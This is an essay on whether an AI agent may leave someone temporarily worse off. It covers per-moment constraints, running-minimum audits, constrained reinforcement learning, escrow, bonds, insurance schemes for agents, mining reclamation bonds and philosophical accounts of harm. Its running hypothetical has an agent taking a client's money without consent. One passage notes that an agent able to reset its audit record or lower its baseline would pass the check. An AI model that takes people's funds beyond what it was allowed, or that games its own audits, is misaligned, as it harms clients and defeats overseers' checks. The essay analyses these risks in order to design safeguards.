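Someone who knows only that A received 20,000 doses this month can't say whether this was fair, since it depends on what B received before. Alamdari and colleagues therefore score a whole history, and their scheme has three parts. A status function U takes the history up to time t and returns one number per person (or country) for how well they are doing, here the doses received so far. A filter B returns 1 at the times when someone should assess fairness and 0 at all others. An extended aggregation function W combines the status numbers from the selected times into a single score:

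score = W(U at time t₁, U at time t₂, …, U at time tₖ), where t₁ to tₖ are the times at which B = 1.

Different choices of when to assess produce the four kinds of fairness that they define:

- Long-term fairness uses only the end of the history. Both vaccine plans do equally well.
- Periodic fairness uses every p-th step. An assessment every two months finds a gap of 40,000 doses in month 2 of the cheaper plan and none in month 4.
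- Anytime fairness uses every step, and finds gaps of 20,000, 40,000, 20,000 and 0.
- Bounded fairness uses whichever times the filter selects, for instance each time another million doses have gone out.

The aggregation function, which combines the results from different times, matters as much as the timing. The gap in the cheaper plan is 20,000 doses when averaged over the four months, but 40,000 on a score that depends only on the worst time point. Alamdari and colleagues call such a score "Rawlsian with respect to time", after the philosopher John Rawls, who judged societies by how their worst-off members fare. They also discuss scores in which unfairness to someone at one time can cancel out unfairness in their favour at another, so assessing every step doesn't by itself stop later gains from offsetting earlier losses.

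To learn a fair policy, an agent has to remember enough of the past. Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state and update it after every action. They prove that a finite memory is enough if and only if the status function takes finitely many values and a finite-state machine can compute its value for every history. A count that can grow without limit doesn't meet these conditions, although in practice an agent may not run long enough for that to matter.

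Their learning algorithm, FairQCM, uses the memory to learn from imagined experiences as well as real ones. Suppose a server gives a doughnut to the second customer, who has had one so far. The server's memory doesn't affect who is standing at the counter, so the algorithm can work out what the same action would have scored if that customer had already had two or three. Alamdari and colleagues prove that the simple version, which keeps a table of values for every state and action, learns the best policy given enough experience and suitable learning rates.

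They tested a neural-network version, FairQCM, in two simulations. In the first, a shop bakes one doughnut per step for 100 steps. Each of five customers is present with probability 0.8, and a doughnut given to an absent customer is wasted. The score at each step is the sum over customers of log(1 + doughnuts so far), which rises more when the doughnut goes to someone who has had few. A step with a wasted doughnut scores zero. Over ten runs of 1,000 episodes each, FairQCM scored higher than agents that kept the same counts without imagined experiences, agents that kept simplified counts, and an agent with a recurrent network that learned what to remember. The recurrent network learned more quickly not to waste doughnuts.

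The second simulation has a bank and four loan applicants in two groups. At the start, applicants in one group have a 0.5 probability of repaying, and those in the other have a 0.9 probability. Repaying raises an applicant's probability by 0.1 and defaulting lowers it by 0.1. At each step, the bank loses points for any difference in the number of loans the two groups have received so far. It also takes a large penalty if its profit after 40 steps is below 10%. All the methods reached the profit target, and FairQCM treated the groups most equally.

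The imagined experiences may not explain all of this advantage. FairQCM also learned from larger batches, drawn from a larger store of experiences. In the doughnut shop, its batches held 2,048 experiences, compared with 64 for the agents with hand-designed memories. The experiments assessed fairness at every step, so they don't show what an agent would do between monthly assessments.

Fairness and a no-worse-off rule are different requirements. An agent that takes $1,000 from every client treats them equally but leaves them all worse off, while one that gives $500 to a single client creates inequality but harms nobody. The fairness scheme can still express a no-worse-off rule if the status of person i at time t is their welfare margin hᵢ(t) and the aggregation function takes the lowest margin over all people and all times the filter selects. The agent passes if that lowest margin is zero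 or more. Selecting only the final time gives the rule about the final margin, selecting the 1st of each month gives the rule about checks, and selecting every moment gives the trajectory constraint. The rule about the discounted sum needs a different aggregation function, which adds up each person's discounted margins before comparing people.

### A record of the worst moment

Adding memory to the state also lets an auditor apply the trajectory constraint in a single check at the end. Let m(t) be the lowest margin so far. It starts at m(0) = h(0), and after each step

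m(t) = min(m(t−1), h(t)).

For the trajectory with margins of 0, −100, 0, 80 and 80, the recorded worst margin is 0, −100, −100, −100 and −100. An auditor who looks only on day 4 sees both the current margin of $80 and the worst margin of −$100. The condition m(T) ≥ 0 holds exactly when the margin was never negative.

The record takes one number per person, however long the agent runs. If Ana starts at her baseline and can't lose more than the $1,000 in her account, her number in whole dollars can only be one of the 1,001 values from 0 down to −1,000, so a finite memory can hold it.

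*State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* uses the same technique with the sign reversed. Zhao and colleagues add to the state a record M of the highest cost so far and, at every step, compute how far the new cost exceeds M, or zero if it doesn't. With costs of 0, 100, 30 and 120, these increments are 0, 100, 0 and 20, which add up to the highest cost, 120. This turns a maximum into a sum, the form reinforcement learning algorithms normally handle. It also replaces a separate constraint for each step with a single one, and they report that the computation needed to solve for the separate constraints grows almost with the cube of the number of steps.

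A total budget can also be written as a per-step rule by tracking how much of it is left. Wachi and colleagues do this by requiring that the next cost not exceed the remaining budget. If an agent has a $50 budget and has already cost Ana $20, it may cost her at most $30 more. But the agent could still cost her the whole $50 in one day, so a constraint in per-step form protects Ana at every moment only if the limit is zero throughout.

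The running minimum works only if the agent can't alter it. If the agent in case A could reset the record to zero, its plan would pass the check again. The bank or another outside party should therefore keep the record. It should also compute the margin and the baseline, because an agent that could lower the baseline could pass without changing the record. The record also misses any drop in the margin that happens between measurements, so a daily reading can miss a loan that lasts an hour.

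The minimum also doesn't reflect how long a loss lasts. Being $100 short for a day and being $100 short for a year both give a minimum of −$100. An auditor who wants the agent to repair losses quickly therefore also needs to penalize each day of shortfall.

### What trained agents have achieved

Zhao and colleagues point out that an agent with no prior knowledge of how its actions affect the world can't be sure of avoiding every violation while it learns, since it may discover that an action is a violation only by taking it. Wachi and colleagues reported no violations even during training, in a grid world and in a standard set of simulated robot tasks, but they assumed that the agent could estimate its uncertainty about the safety costs and had an emergency stop that would return it to the starting state. Ana's agent can't return to its starting state this way once it has paid her money to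 somebody else.

Work from 2026 mostly improves how well agents keep to constraints after training. A common method penalises the agent for violations and raises the penalty weight while it violates too much. According to Zhang and colleagues, using a single weight for all states tends to make the agent too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. A neural network can set a separate weight for each state instead, but in earlier work these weights swung up and down during training, and so did the agent's behaviour. Zhang and colleagues reduced the swings by adding an extra penalty that grows with the square of the violation and by training the network towards a calculated target weight.

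They compared their method with seven others on eight tasks in which simulated robots had to reach targets without entering hazards, press the right buttons or keep to a speed limit. Averaged over five training runs, their method had the best overall combination of high reward and low cost. In the harder button tasks, the other methods tended either to violate the constraints badly or to become so cautious that they did the task poorly. But the comparison uses average cost per episode, and the method ran with the tolerance of 0.1, so the results show fewer violations than before but don't show that the margin never goes negative. The proof that training converges also needs assumptions that neural networks don't strictly meet, such as exact approximation.

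Two other 2026 methods stop an agent from offsetting a violation with good behaviour later. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) shortens the agent's effective future whenever it violates a constraint, so later reward counts for less. If each day on which Ana was short halved the weight of later reward, the $40 profit in case A would be worth almost nothing to the agent after 25 days. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) trains a spacecraft to catch and steady a tumbling object. At every step, the training procedure may end the episode, with a probability that rises with the severity of the worst violation at that moment. The agent is therefore penalised for a hard knock on contact when it happens, however gentle the rest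 of the capture is. For less important constraints, the probability stays below 1 so that the agent can learn to recover.

Kushwaha and Biron find that the main obstacle to wider use of such methods is still applying them to systems that have many variables or that the agent sees only in part. This matters a lot for a no-worse-off rule. A simulated robot can measure its distance to a hazard at every step, but an agent sees only part of a client's life, and her baseline is a world that never happened. Current methods therefore suit simple quantities, such as an account balance, better than welfare in general.

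### Ana's cases under the constraint

In case A, the agent breaks the constraint on the 3rd, and returning the money on the 28th doesn't change this, even with interest. To use her money, the agent has to keep her from ever being short, for instance by leaving $1,000 of its own in her account while it uses hers. The constraint also covers losses that are hard to price, such as 25 days of worry about the rent, because it forbids the shortfall that causes them.

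Case B also fails on the 3rd, provided that the margin measures the money Ana can spend. An auditor who counted the promise at face value would record a minimum of zero and pass the agent. An auditor who counts only spendable money can identify the violation on the 3rd, while the agent still has the $1,000 to give back, instead of waiting two years to learn whether it broke the rule.

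## The view that repayment must be secured before the harm

A third position lets an agent leave someone temporarily worse off, but only once an outside party holds enough money to make up the loss. This appeals because an auditor can check, before the agent touches Ana's account, that a bank holds $1,000 that she can claim and the agent can't withdraw. If Ana had to rely on a company to pay her in two years, the auditor could only predict whether it would.

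Let S(t) be the amount that Ana could collect at time t even if the agent and its operator did nothing more for her. The rule is then

h(t) + S(t) ≥ 0 at every t.

If a bank holds the $1,000 in custody, the sum in case B is zero, as it was when the auditor counted the promise at face value. But this money is still there if the operator goes bankrupt or changes its mind.

Security also changes which plans are profitable. An agent gains nothing by keeping Ana's $1,000 if it then forfeits $1,000 in security. Guarantors also avoid plans they expect to fail, so some bad plans stop before anyone loses anything. The rule permits more useful actions than a constraint that applies at every moment. For example, the payment that lowers Ana's account to $900 for a day before raising it to $1,200 needs only a one-day guarantee of $100.

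Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, argues that repayment must be secured before the harm because AI agents own no assets and nobody can sue them. A victim who waits until afterward may find nothing to collect. Xu proposes holding the money in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases funds only when preset conditions are met.

### Who bears the loss

Several existing arrangements put money out of reach in advance, and they place the loss on different people.

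| Arrangement | What happens in advance | Who bears the loss if the agent fails |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A third party takes custody of a payment and releases it only on success | The agent loses its fee; the customer bears any further damage |
| Collateral | The agent or its operator pledges an asset | The agent or operator, up to the value of the asset |
| Performance bond | A surety (a guarantor, often an insurer) undertakes to pay or to finish the work | The surety, which may try to recover the money from the operator |
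| Insurance | Someone pays a premium for cover | The insurer, up to the policy limit |
| Staking | The agent deposits funds that it forfeits for misconduct | The agent loses its stake; the victim bears the loss unless the stake goes to them |

A stake can punish an agent without compensating the people the agent has harmed. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) treats staking as a way to raise what an agent loses through misconduct, so that cheating is less profitable than keeping a good reputation. In *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing large numbers of agents, half of a forfeited stake goes to a treasury and half to an insurance pool. Xu suggests that agents without assets could stake their reputation instead. This might deter them, but it would not give Ana any money for her rent.

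If the security is insurance, whether the victim is paid depends on the wording of the policy. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), most agent risk sits in existing policies that don't mention it or charge for it. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists one product that covers agent liability up to $50 million, but also an insurer's clause that excludes AI absolutely. A policy should count as security only if it expressly covers the action in question.

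### The Agentic Risk Standard

The most detailed scheme for agents is the Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua, Peng and colleagues proposed in *Quantifying Trust* (April 2026). It is a set of rules for holding and paying out money when someone hires an agent. The team includes researchers from Microsoft Research, Google DeepMind, Columbia and Stanford. It also includes people from t54.ai, whose GitHub account hosts the code, and from Virtuals ACP, which has its own payment protocol for agents. t54.ai and Virtuals ACP may gain if the standard spreads.

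The standard has three main roles. A requestor, either a person or that person's assistant agent, orders a job. A business agent does it, and an underwriter prices the risk and agrees to bear some of it. An evaluator may also judge the result and settle disputes.

Hua and colleagues divide jobs by what the customer hands over before anyone can verify the result. In a fee-only job, such as making slides, the customer risks only the fee, so escrow is enough. In a fund-involving job, such as trading, the agent needs the customer's money, called the principal, before it can start. Escrow can't protect that money because the agent has to use it, so the standard adds optional cover from the underwriter.

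Every job goes through five phases (request, negotiation, transaction, evaluation and closed) or ends as cancelled. Hua and colleagues use the example of Andy, whose assistant agent hires a business agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars:

1. The assistant submits the request and offers a fee of $0.50. The business agent asks for $2, the assistant accepts, and both sign the same agreement.
2. The assistant locks the $2 fee in escrow.
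3. The business agent asks the underwriter to cover the $10. The underwriter charges a premium of $0.20 and requires $1 of collateral. Andy pays the premium and the business agent locks the $1.
4. The assistant and either Andy or the underwriter approve the release of the $10, and the business agent receives it.
5. The business agent exchanges the money and submits the bank's receipt. The evaluator compares the result with the agreement.
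6. If the job passes, the business agent gets its fee and its collateral back. If it fails, Andy gets the fee back and can file a claim. For a failure that the policy covers, the underwriter pays his loss up to the policy limit, and the business agent may forfeit its collateral.

During the transaction phase, the fee and the principal each move through their own series of states, and each state permits only certain actions. If Andy declines to pay the premium or the business agent refuses to post collateral, the job enters an override state. The job then ends unless Andy signs a statement accepting the whole risk. If it ends before the $10 moves, the business agent gets back any collateral it posted, and the agreement determines whether Andy gets his premium back.

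This is weaker than the view requires. If the agent loses all $10 and the policy covers it, only $1 comes from money the business agent locked in advance, and the other $9 depends on the underwriter. The standard allows the underwriter to keep a locked reserve for claims but doesn't require one, so Andy may be relying on the underwriter's promise instead of the agent's. To satisfy h(t) + S(t) ≥ 0 strictly, the underwriter would have to lock the $9 as well.

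Hua and colleagues tested the standard in a simulation of 5,000 fund-involving jobs. For each job, the program drew an amount M, with a median of about $55, and a probability p that the agent would lose all of it, with a mean of 15%. The underwriter estimated this probability as p̂ and set the collateral D and the premium Π:

D = M / (1 + e^(−s(p̂ − m)))

Π = p̂ · (M − D) · (1 + λ)

Here m is the estimated risk at which the collateral equals half of M, s sets how steeply the collateral rises around that point, and λ is the underwriter's markup. If M is $1,000, p̂ and m are both 15%, and the markup is 20%, the collateral is $500 and the premium is 0.15 × $500 × 1.2 = $90.

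Users bought cover if the premium was lower than the loss they expected, which they estimated from 100 past transactions. Business agents became less willing to post collateral as the amount rose, agreeing 90% of the time when it was negligible and 10% of the time when it equalled M. When an agent refused, half of the users went ahead without cover.

With perfect risk estimates and no markup, users chose cover in 44.6% of transactions and their average loss fell by 61%, but the underwriter finished 1,412 in debt. With a 10% markup, it finished 3,419 ahead. At double the fair premium, only 12.6% of users had cover and the average loss fell by only 24%. The collateral requirement also prevented some risky jobs, so failures fell by 12% to 23%.

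User losses fell most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter missed most of the risk and sold cover too cheaply. In the extreme case, the underwriter finished 67,483 in debt. The program recorded every covered user as fully repaid, even if the underwriter had no money left, and it left premiums out of users' losses. The figures therefore measure how much loss moves to the underwriter, but not whether the underwriter could pay. Hua and colleagues did not try to match real failure rates, and regard estimating risk as the main obstacle to such schemes.

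### A price on every action

In the May 2026 working paper *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, Chen prices single actions instead of whole jobs. Software estimates the risk of each action before the agent takes it and charges a toll against a fixed budget. Chen's only listed affiliation is National Chengchi University.

A toll applies only to actions with side effects. The contract lists the parts of the outside world that matter, such as bank ledgers, databases, messages to other people and legal commitments. An action has a side effect if it changes what is likely to happen to any of these and the agent can't freely undo the change by itself within set limits on time and cost. Payments and sent emails count, but the agent's private reasoning does not. The time limit matters for transient harm because, if the contract treated anything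 reversible within an hour as free of side effects, an agent could borrow Ana's money for 50 minutes without paying a toll.

The toll compares the action with a safe default, the least committing action that still serves the same purpose. For "send the email" the default is to save a draft, and for "pay the invoice" it is to prepare the payment for someone's approval. The contract fixes the default in advance, because an operator who could choose it later would pick whichever one made the toll smallest. The toll is

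toll = ρ(loss if the agent acts) − ρ(loss if it takes the safe default),

where ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single amount. Chen's main example of ρ gives large losses extra weight. For a single step, its formula is

ρ(L) = (1/k) · ln E[e^(kL)],

where a higher k means more caution. Suppose a payment has a 10% chance of losing $1,000 and the safe default loses nothing. The expected loss is $100, but with k = 0.001 the toll is about $159. An action that reduces risk carries no toll but earns no credit either, so returning Ana's money would not refund the toll for taking it.

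Time consistency is a condition on how ρ ranks risks at different times. If trade X will look no riskier than trade Y at noon, whatever happens in the morning, a time-consistent measure must also rank X no riskier than Y in the morning. Some common measures, such as the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases, can break this condition when recalculated at each step. An agent might then start a plan that the same measure would later give it reason to abandon. Chen avoids this by working backwards from the final date, one step at a time.

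This kind of consistency doesn't protect anyone from a temporary loss during the period, because Chen's formulas measure only the total loss at the end. Case A would count as no loss unless the contract also put a price on the time Ana went without her money.

The software lets the agent act only if a cautious upper estimate of the toll fits in the remaining budget, and then deducts that estimate. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a human. With a budget of $400, the agent could make the $159 payment twice, leaving $82, but not a third time. Chen proves that the true tolls stay within the budget as long as none of the upper estimates is too low.

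Chen also shows that an agent can't lower its total toll by splitting a payment into smaller ones within one account. For example, if the total toll is E²/10,000 dollars once the agent has put E dollars at risk, a single $1,000 payment incurs a toll of $100. Ten payments of $100 incur tolls of $1, $3, $5 and so on up to $19, which also add up to $100. The proof doesn't cover an agent that spreads payments across different accounts or companies, so the contract has to group these together.

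Chen describes the budget result as a guarantee about reserves and does not claim that tolls improve outcomes. The result limits how much estimated risk an insurer takes on, but somebody still has to ensure that the reserve exists and that Ana can claim from it.

### Bonds for restoring mined land

The longest practical test of this view comes from mining. A mine damages land for years, and by the time the company is supposed to restore it, the company may have no money. Many governments therefore require financial security in advance.

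There is some evidence that securing repayment in advance works. *Federal Land Management* (1987), a report by GAO (now called the Government Accountability Office), which audits government programmes for Congress, reviewed mines in US national forests. Of 214 sites with financial guarantees, 157 were still operating. GAO counted 56 of the other 57 as restored or on the way to being restored, and concluded that guarantees ensure that operators restore the land. The count alone doesn't show how many operators would have restored the land without a guarantee.

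GAO's *Hardrock Mining* (2005) examined sites where companies had stopped work on land managed by the federal Bureau of Land Management without restoring it. The Bureau identified 48 such sites. Security was inadequate at 25 of them because some had none, some had too little, and some guarantors had gone bankrupt. The estimated cost of restoring the 43 sites with estimates was about $136 million. Security had paid or guaranteed $69 million of this and other sources had provided $10.6 million, which left $56.4 million unfunded.

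GAO chose these 48 sites because the companies had failed to restore the land, so the sites don't represent all mines. They do show how much security is worth when a company leaves the land unrestored. The rules were also looser when many of these mines opened. The Bureau rarely required security in the 1980s and often capped it at $1,000 or $2,000 an acre in the 1990s. It has required companies to cover the full estimated cost before they start only since 2001.

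Canadian audits found much larger gaps in money terms. At the end of 2014, the province of Alberta held C$1.57 billion against estimated restoration costs of C$20.8 billion, according to the Auditor General of Alberta (2015). The Auditor General of Alberta (2019) later reported C$1.46 billion against C$28.35 billion, so the share covered had fallen from about 8% to 5%. Many of the mines may still restore their land, so most of this gap is not yet a loss.

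Alberta's programme allowed the gap by design, because it counts the resource still in the ground as an asset that offsets the company's obligations. That asset is worth least when prices collapse, which is also when companies are most likely to fail. Coal companies in Alberta chose to provide full security instead. In neighbouring British Columbia, CIM Magazine's *Rethinking regulation* reported that an earlier audit had estimated a C$1.2 billion shortfall. The Auditor General of British Columbia's *Oversight of Major Mines* (2022) put the March 2021 shortfall at about C$1.14 billion.

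Some security is only the company's own promise. US coal companies could "self-bond", guaranteeing the cost of restoration with their own finances. In 2018, GAO recommended ending this practice (Occupational Health & Safety, *GAO Recommends Eliminating Coal Mine Operators' Self-Bonding*, 2018). A self-bond is close to the agent's written promise in case B, because it loses its value if the company fails.

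Totals can also hide individual shortfalls. According to GAO's 2009 testimony *Hardrock Mining*, the Bureau of Land Management understated its shortfall by $33 million because it counted extra security at some mines against gaps at others, although the law doesn't let it move money between mines. The Audit Office of New South Wales warned of the same restriction in *Regulating mine rehabilitation* (2025). The state held around A$4 billion in deposits, but the auditors thought the amounts for each mine were likely to be inadequate, partly because the regulator updates its cost rates only about every four years. An agent's operator could make the same mistake by reporting one large reserve for all its clients when Ana can claim from only part of it.

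### How far the security reaches

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested bonds for harm that agents cause in software. Before an agent may delete database rows, for example, its operator must register the permitted scope, a way to restore the data, a compensation formula and a locked bond. The bond must cover the largest possible payout for this action plus any payouts already outstanding. If something goes wrong, the system restores what it can, then pays for the rest.

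In one run with simulated database failures, restoring data without a bond left 5,000 units of harm uncompensated, where a unit is roughly one deleted row. The bonded system left 2,470. Compensation accounted for only 1,198 units of the difference. The bonded system prevented the other 1,332 by letting fewer actions go ahead. Over a larger set of runs, the total reduction averaged about 50%. A version with ordinary escrow on a central platform achieved exactly the same reduction, so the blockchain didn't reduce losses. Bindschaedler and colleagues value it for keeping the money out of the operator's control.

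They exclude leaked data, irreversible transfers and damage to reputation, since no bond can put these right and nobody can credibly limit the loss in advance. They recommend human approval for such actions. The exclusions are a real weakness of the view, because the worst things an agent could do to Ana may fall outside it. If an agent leaked her medical records, she might receive money, but the records would still be public.

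Even for financial harm, someone has to choose the size of the bond before anyone knows the loss. The victim bears the difference if the bond is too small, while money sits idle and fewer agents take part if it's too large. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) criticises existing proposals for treating the estimate of losses as external to the contract, and argues for basing it on records of what agents do.

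Pooling makes security cheaper only if failures are independent. Suppose 100 clients each have $1,000 at risk and each faces a 1% chance of losing it. A reserve of $5,000 would cover all the losses more than 99.9% of the time. But if all the agents run on the same model and one fault hits every account, the losses are $100,000. Similarly, in a simulation by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a bond worth ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of up to eight failures, but not bursts of 16.

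Somebody also has to decide whether a claim is valid. In their system, a straightforward claim goes through unless someone challenges it in time. Suppose the claimant and the challenger each put up $100, the winner takes the loser's deposit, and checking the claim costs $10. A challenger who thinks the claim is false with probability p expects to gain

100p − 100(1 − p) − 10 = 200p − 110 dollars,

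so challenging pays only if p is above 55%. With small claims, checking may cost more than anyone could win. In a simulation in which claimants exaggerated and nobody challenged them, uncompensated losses rose to about five times the normal level. The evidence is a further difficulty, because in their tests all the records of what had happened came from systems that the operator controlled.

People outside the contract may get nothing. Under the Agentic Risk Standard, only the requestor can file a claim. Suppose Ben hires an agent to pay a bill, and the agent pays it with $1,000 from Ana's account. Ben's bill is paid, so the evaluator passes the job and the agent gets its collateral back. Ana can't file a claim, even though she is the only person who lost money. Liability insurance can cover people like her, but she may have to sue first. A no-worse-off rule protects everyone, so the security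 would have to name everyone the agent could harm, or at least let them claim.

### A deposit for Ana

Case B becomes acceptable on this view if the operator puts $1,000 in escrow before the agent takes anything, with an instruction to pay Ana on the agreed date unless the agent already has. She then gets her $1,000 back even if the operator has closed by then. The deposit has to be separate from the money taken from Ana, because if the agent put her $1,000 in escrow, it would have nothing left to use.

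An operator with $1,000 in cash could use that instead of Ana's money. The arrangement makes more sense with a guarantee, which costs less than the amount it covers. If a surety charged $30 a year, the guarantee would cost $60 over two years and reduce the agent's profit from $100 to $40. If the surety thought the agent was risky and charged $60 a year, the agent would lose $20 and have no reason to take the money.

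A deposit of $1,000 still doesn't pay Ana for waiting. She could have lent the money at 12% a year and had $1,254.40 after two years, so the deposit would have to be that large. The agent earns only $100 with her money, so it could not afford the extra $254.40.

In case A, the agent returns the money on the 28th and the operator gets its deposit back. The deposit protected Ana against a default that never happened, but she still had no money when her rent was due. She could have paid the rent if she had been able to draw on the deposit on the 15th. But with access to it at any time, she would never have been short, and the agent would have satisfied the constraint at every moment.

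Otherwise the agent needs Ana's consent. Even when the collateral is good, lenders can refuse, charge interest or ask for the money back before the rent is due. Andy signed an agreement and paid a premium before his $10 moved, but nobody asked Ana for her consent.

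## Does a harm that is later undone or repaid still count?

In case A, Ana has her $1,000 back on the 28th, and the three views differ on whether the 25 days before that still count against the agent. Part of the difference is about what harm is. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh, 2022) separates a harmed state from the action that causes it. If Ann throws a stone that breaks Bob's nose, the broken nose is the harm, and Ann harms Bob by throwing the stone. Applying a no-worse-off rule requires establishing both whether Ana is in a harmed state and whether the agent put her there.

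### Was Ana harmed?

Philosophers have three main accounts of what it takes to suffer harm:

- On the counterfactual account, a person suffers harm if some event leaves them worse off than they would have been without it.
- On the temporal account, a person suffers harm if they are worse off than they were before.
- On the non-comparative account, a person suffers harm if they are badly off, whatever their past or their alternatives.

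With the usual baseline, the welfare margin h(t) is a counterfactual comparison. In case A it is negative on the 15th, so Ana is harmed as of that date, and zero on the 1st of the next month, so she is not harmed as of then. The counterfactual account doesn't specify when to make the comparison, so people who judge harm by the net result and people who want a constraint at every moment can both accept the account and still disagree about case A.

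It also leaves open whether "worse off" means worse off overall or in some respect. Unruh's example is a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. The bonus she gets may leave her better off overall, but the twisted ankle is still a harm. Philosophers call this a pro tanto harm. Going without $1,000 for 25 days is a pro tanto harm to Ana even if her month as a whole went no worse.

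The counterfactual account has trouble when a second cause would have done at least as much harm in the first one's absence. In an example from *Harm* (Rabenberg 2015), Jim breaks someone's arm, but if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. The victim is no worse off than they would have been without Jim, so the broken arm doesn't count as a harm under this account. Rabenberg considers this objection fatal. The same problem arises if two agents have access to Ana's account and each would take the $1,000 on the 3rd if the other didn't. Without the first agent her balance would still be zero, so her margin is zero too, and the first agent passes even a constraint that applies at every moment. A baseline fixed in advance at $1,000 avoids this problem.

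The temporal account handles both examples, because the victim had a sound arm a moment earlier and Ana had $1,000 on the 2nd. On this account, the harm in case A lasts from the 3rd to the 28th. Critics object that the account puts blame on the wrong people, such as a doctor who gives a dying patient a drug that slows the decline, since the patient is still worse off afterwards than before. Unruh replies that the patient does suffer harm, but that this doesn't mean the doctor caused it. A harder case is someone born with a painful condition, who has never been better off and so would count as unharmed.

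On the temporal account, missing out on the $8.22 in interest that Ana's money could have earned in those 25 days isn't a loss, because she never had it. Unruh thinks that losses generally support a claim to compensation and that mere failures to receive a benefit don't. On that reasoning, Ana has a clearer claim to the $1,000 than to the interest.

On the non-comparative account, the answer depends on Ana's circumstances. She is probably badly off if her bank account is empty and she has rent to pay, but not if she has millions elsewhere. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin, who defends an account of this kind, accepts that a billionaire who accidentally loses $1,000 suffers no harm. Rabenberg thinks the billionaire suffers the same small harm whether the money is lost or stolen, although theft would also be a wrong.

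In Shiffrin's version, a harm is a condition that clashes severely with a person's will. Ana wants to pay her rent and can't, so she suffers harm for as long as that lasts. The account's implications are less clear if she never looks at her balance and has no bills that month. In Rabenberg's closest parallel, someone breaks an unconscious person's arm and then restores it to its original state. The victim's will is not involved, yet Rabenberg thinks the break harms them and the repair benefits them. Defenders of Shiffrin's account could reply that a person's will includes what they would object to if they were awake. Rabenberg answers that a broken arm would still harm a man so depressed that he has no wishes. These arguments rest on intuitions about cases, and Rabenberg admits that other people will have different ones.

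Unruh's own account combines the other two. A person suffers harm if they are in ill-being (their life is going badly), or if their well-being is lower than it was before. The first condition covers the person born in pain, and the second covers the billionaire. Ana meets the second condition from the 3rd to the 28th, whether or not she has rent to pay.

Unruh also suggests measuring the severity of a loss by multiplying its size by how long it lasts. A drop from 100 to 50 for ten years has a severity of 500. Ana's loss in case A is $1,000 × 25 days, or 25,000 dollar-days. In case B, it is 730,000 dollar-days even if the agent repays her on time. Unruh calls the formula overly simple, but it gives a brief loss less weight than a permanent one of the same size.

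Later welfare doesn't reduce this figure. In one of Unruh's cases, a potion lowers Dora's welfare from 100 to zero, after which it rises by 1 a year until she dies at 100. Her losses add up to 5,050 over the years, and so does the welfare she enjoys. Unruh refuses to subtract one from the other and conclude that she suffered no harm overall, because the losses are measured from her earlier level and the welfare from a neutral level.

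On all these accounts, repayment can end Ana's harmed state, but it doesn't change the fact that she was in one. People who count only the net result must also assume that a harm no longer matters once someone has fully made up for it. That assumption comes up in a debate about welfare over time.

### Moments and whole lives

A margin at time t makes sense only if people have a level of welfare at time t. Rabenberg assumes that they do, because the components of well-being, such as bodily health, are states a person can be in at one time and not at another. The value of a whole life could then be the sum of the values of its moments, a view Ben Bradley defends in *Well-Being and Death* (2009).

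In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), David Velleman accepts that people have welfare at particular moments but denies that the welfare of a whole life is the sum of those moments. If two lives contain equally good and bad periods, but one improves over time and the other declines, most people would think the improving life better. Velleman argues that this is because later events can change what earlier ones contribute to a life. Ten unhappy years of marriage contribute more to the value of a couple's lives if they learn from them and become happy together than if they divorce and find equal happiness with other people.

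Ben Bramble goes further in *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being* (2018), arguing that only whole lives have welfare, so a person has no level of welfare on a particular day.

Suppose an agent causes Ana an hour of suffering that puts her 10 units below her baseline, and later gives her an hour that is 10 units above it. The theories describe this differently:

- If welfare belongs to moments and a life is their sum, Ana had a margin of −10 for an hour. Her lifetime total is unchanged, because −10 + 10 = 0.
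- On Velleman's view, the two hours may not cancel out. A payment that has no connection with the suffering may leave it as a dead loss, while a later success that grew out of it might do more than make up for it.
- On Bramble's view, the only comparison is between Ana's actual life and the life she would otherwise have had. If the later hour makes the two lives equally good, she has lost nothing, and there was never a margin of −10.

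The last view gives the most support to the claim that full repayment leaves nothing to complain about. Its critics can point out that someone in severe pain seems to be badly off now, and has reason to want it to stop even if compensation is certain. A whole-life theorist can agree that pain normally makes a life worse and that people should avoid it for that reason. But the theorist denies that the pain is a separate loss when the rest of the life fully makes up for it. This position is consistent but hard to accept, because it leaves no sense in which Ana's welfare was lower during the hour than after it.

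Even if Bramble is right, it doesn't follow that audits should be monthly. The next 1st is not the end of Ana's life, so a zero margin on that date is no better a measure of her lifetime welfare than a negative margin on the 15th. An auditor who waited until her life ended would be too late to help her. But a constraint on her bank balance can apply every day under any of these theories of welfare, because her account has a balance every day.

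### Why offsetting differs from compensation

People often think that adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere is acceptable if they remove at least as much. If that is right, some increases in harm are acceptable when whoever caused them also cancels them, and an AI agent that borrows Ana's money might claim the same excuse. In *Offsetting Harm*, Deigan (2021) uses a deliberately artificial example to examine when this excuse works.

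An innocent person, C, is about to get a mildly painful electric shock from a machine that belongs to B. The more weight on the machine's scale, the more the shock will hurt. The scale holds 7 lb. A bystander, A, may remove a weight only by adding one or by paying a large fee.

| Case | What A does | Pain to C | Deigan's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zap Non-Interference | Nothing | As expected | Permissible |
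| Zap Increase | Adds 1 lb | Worse | Impermissible |
| Zap Offsetting (Negative) | Adds 1 lb and removes 2 lb | Milder | Permissible |
| Zap Offsetting | Adds a red 1 lb weight and removes a blue one | As expected | Permissible |
| Zap Replacement | Stops B's zap, then zaps C at the same voltage | As expected | Impermissible |

Zap Offsetting and Zap Replacement leave C equally well off, so a rule about C's final welfare can't tell them apart.

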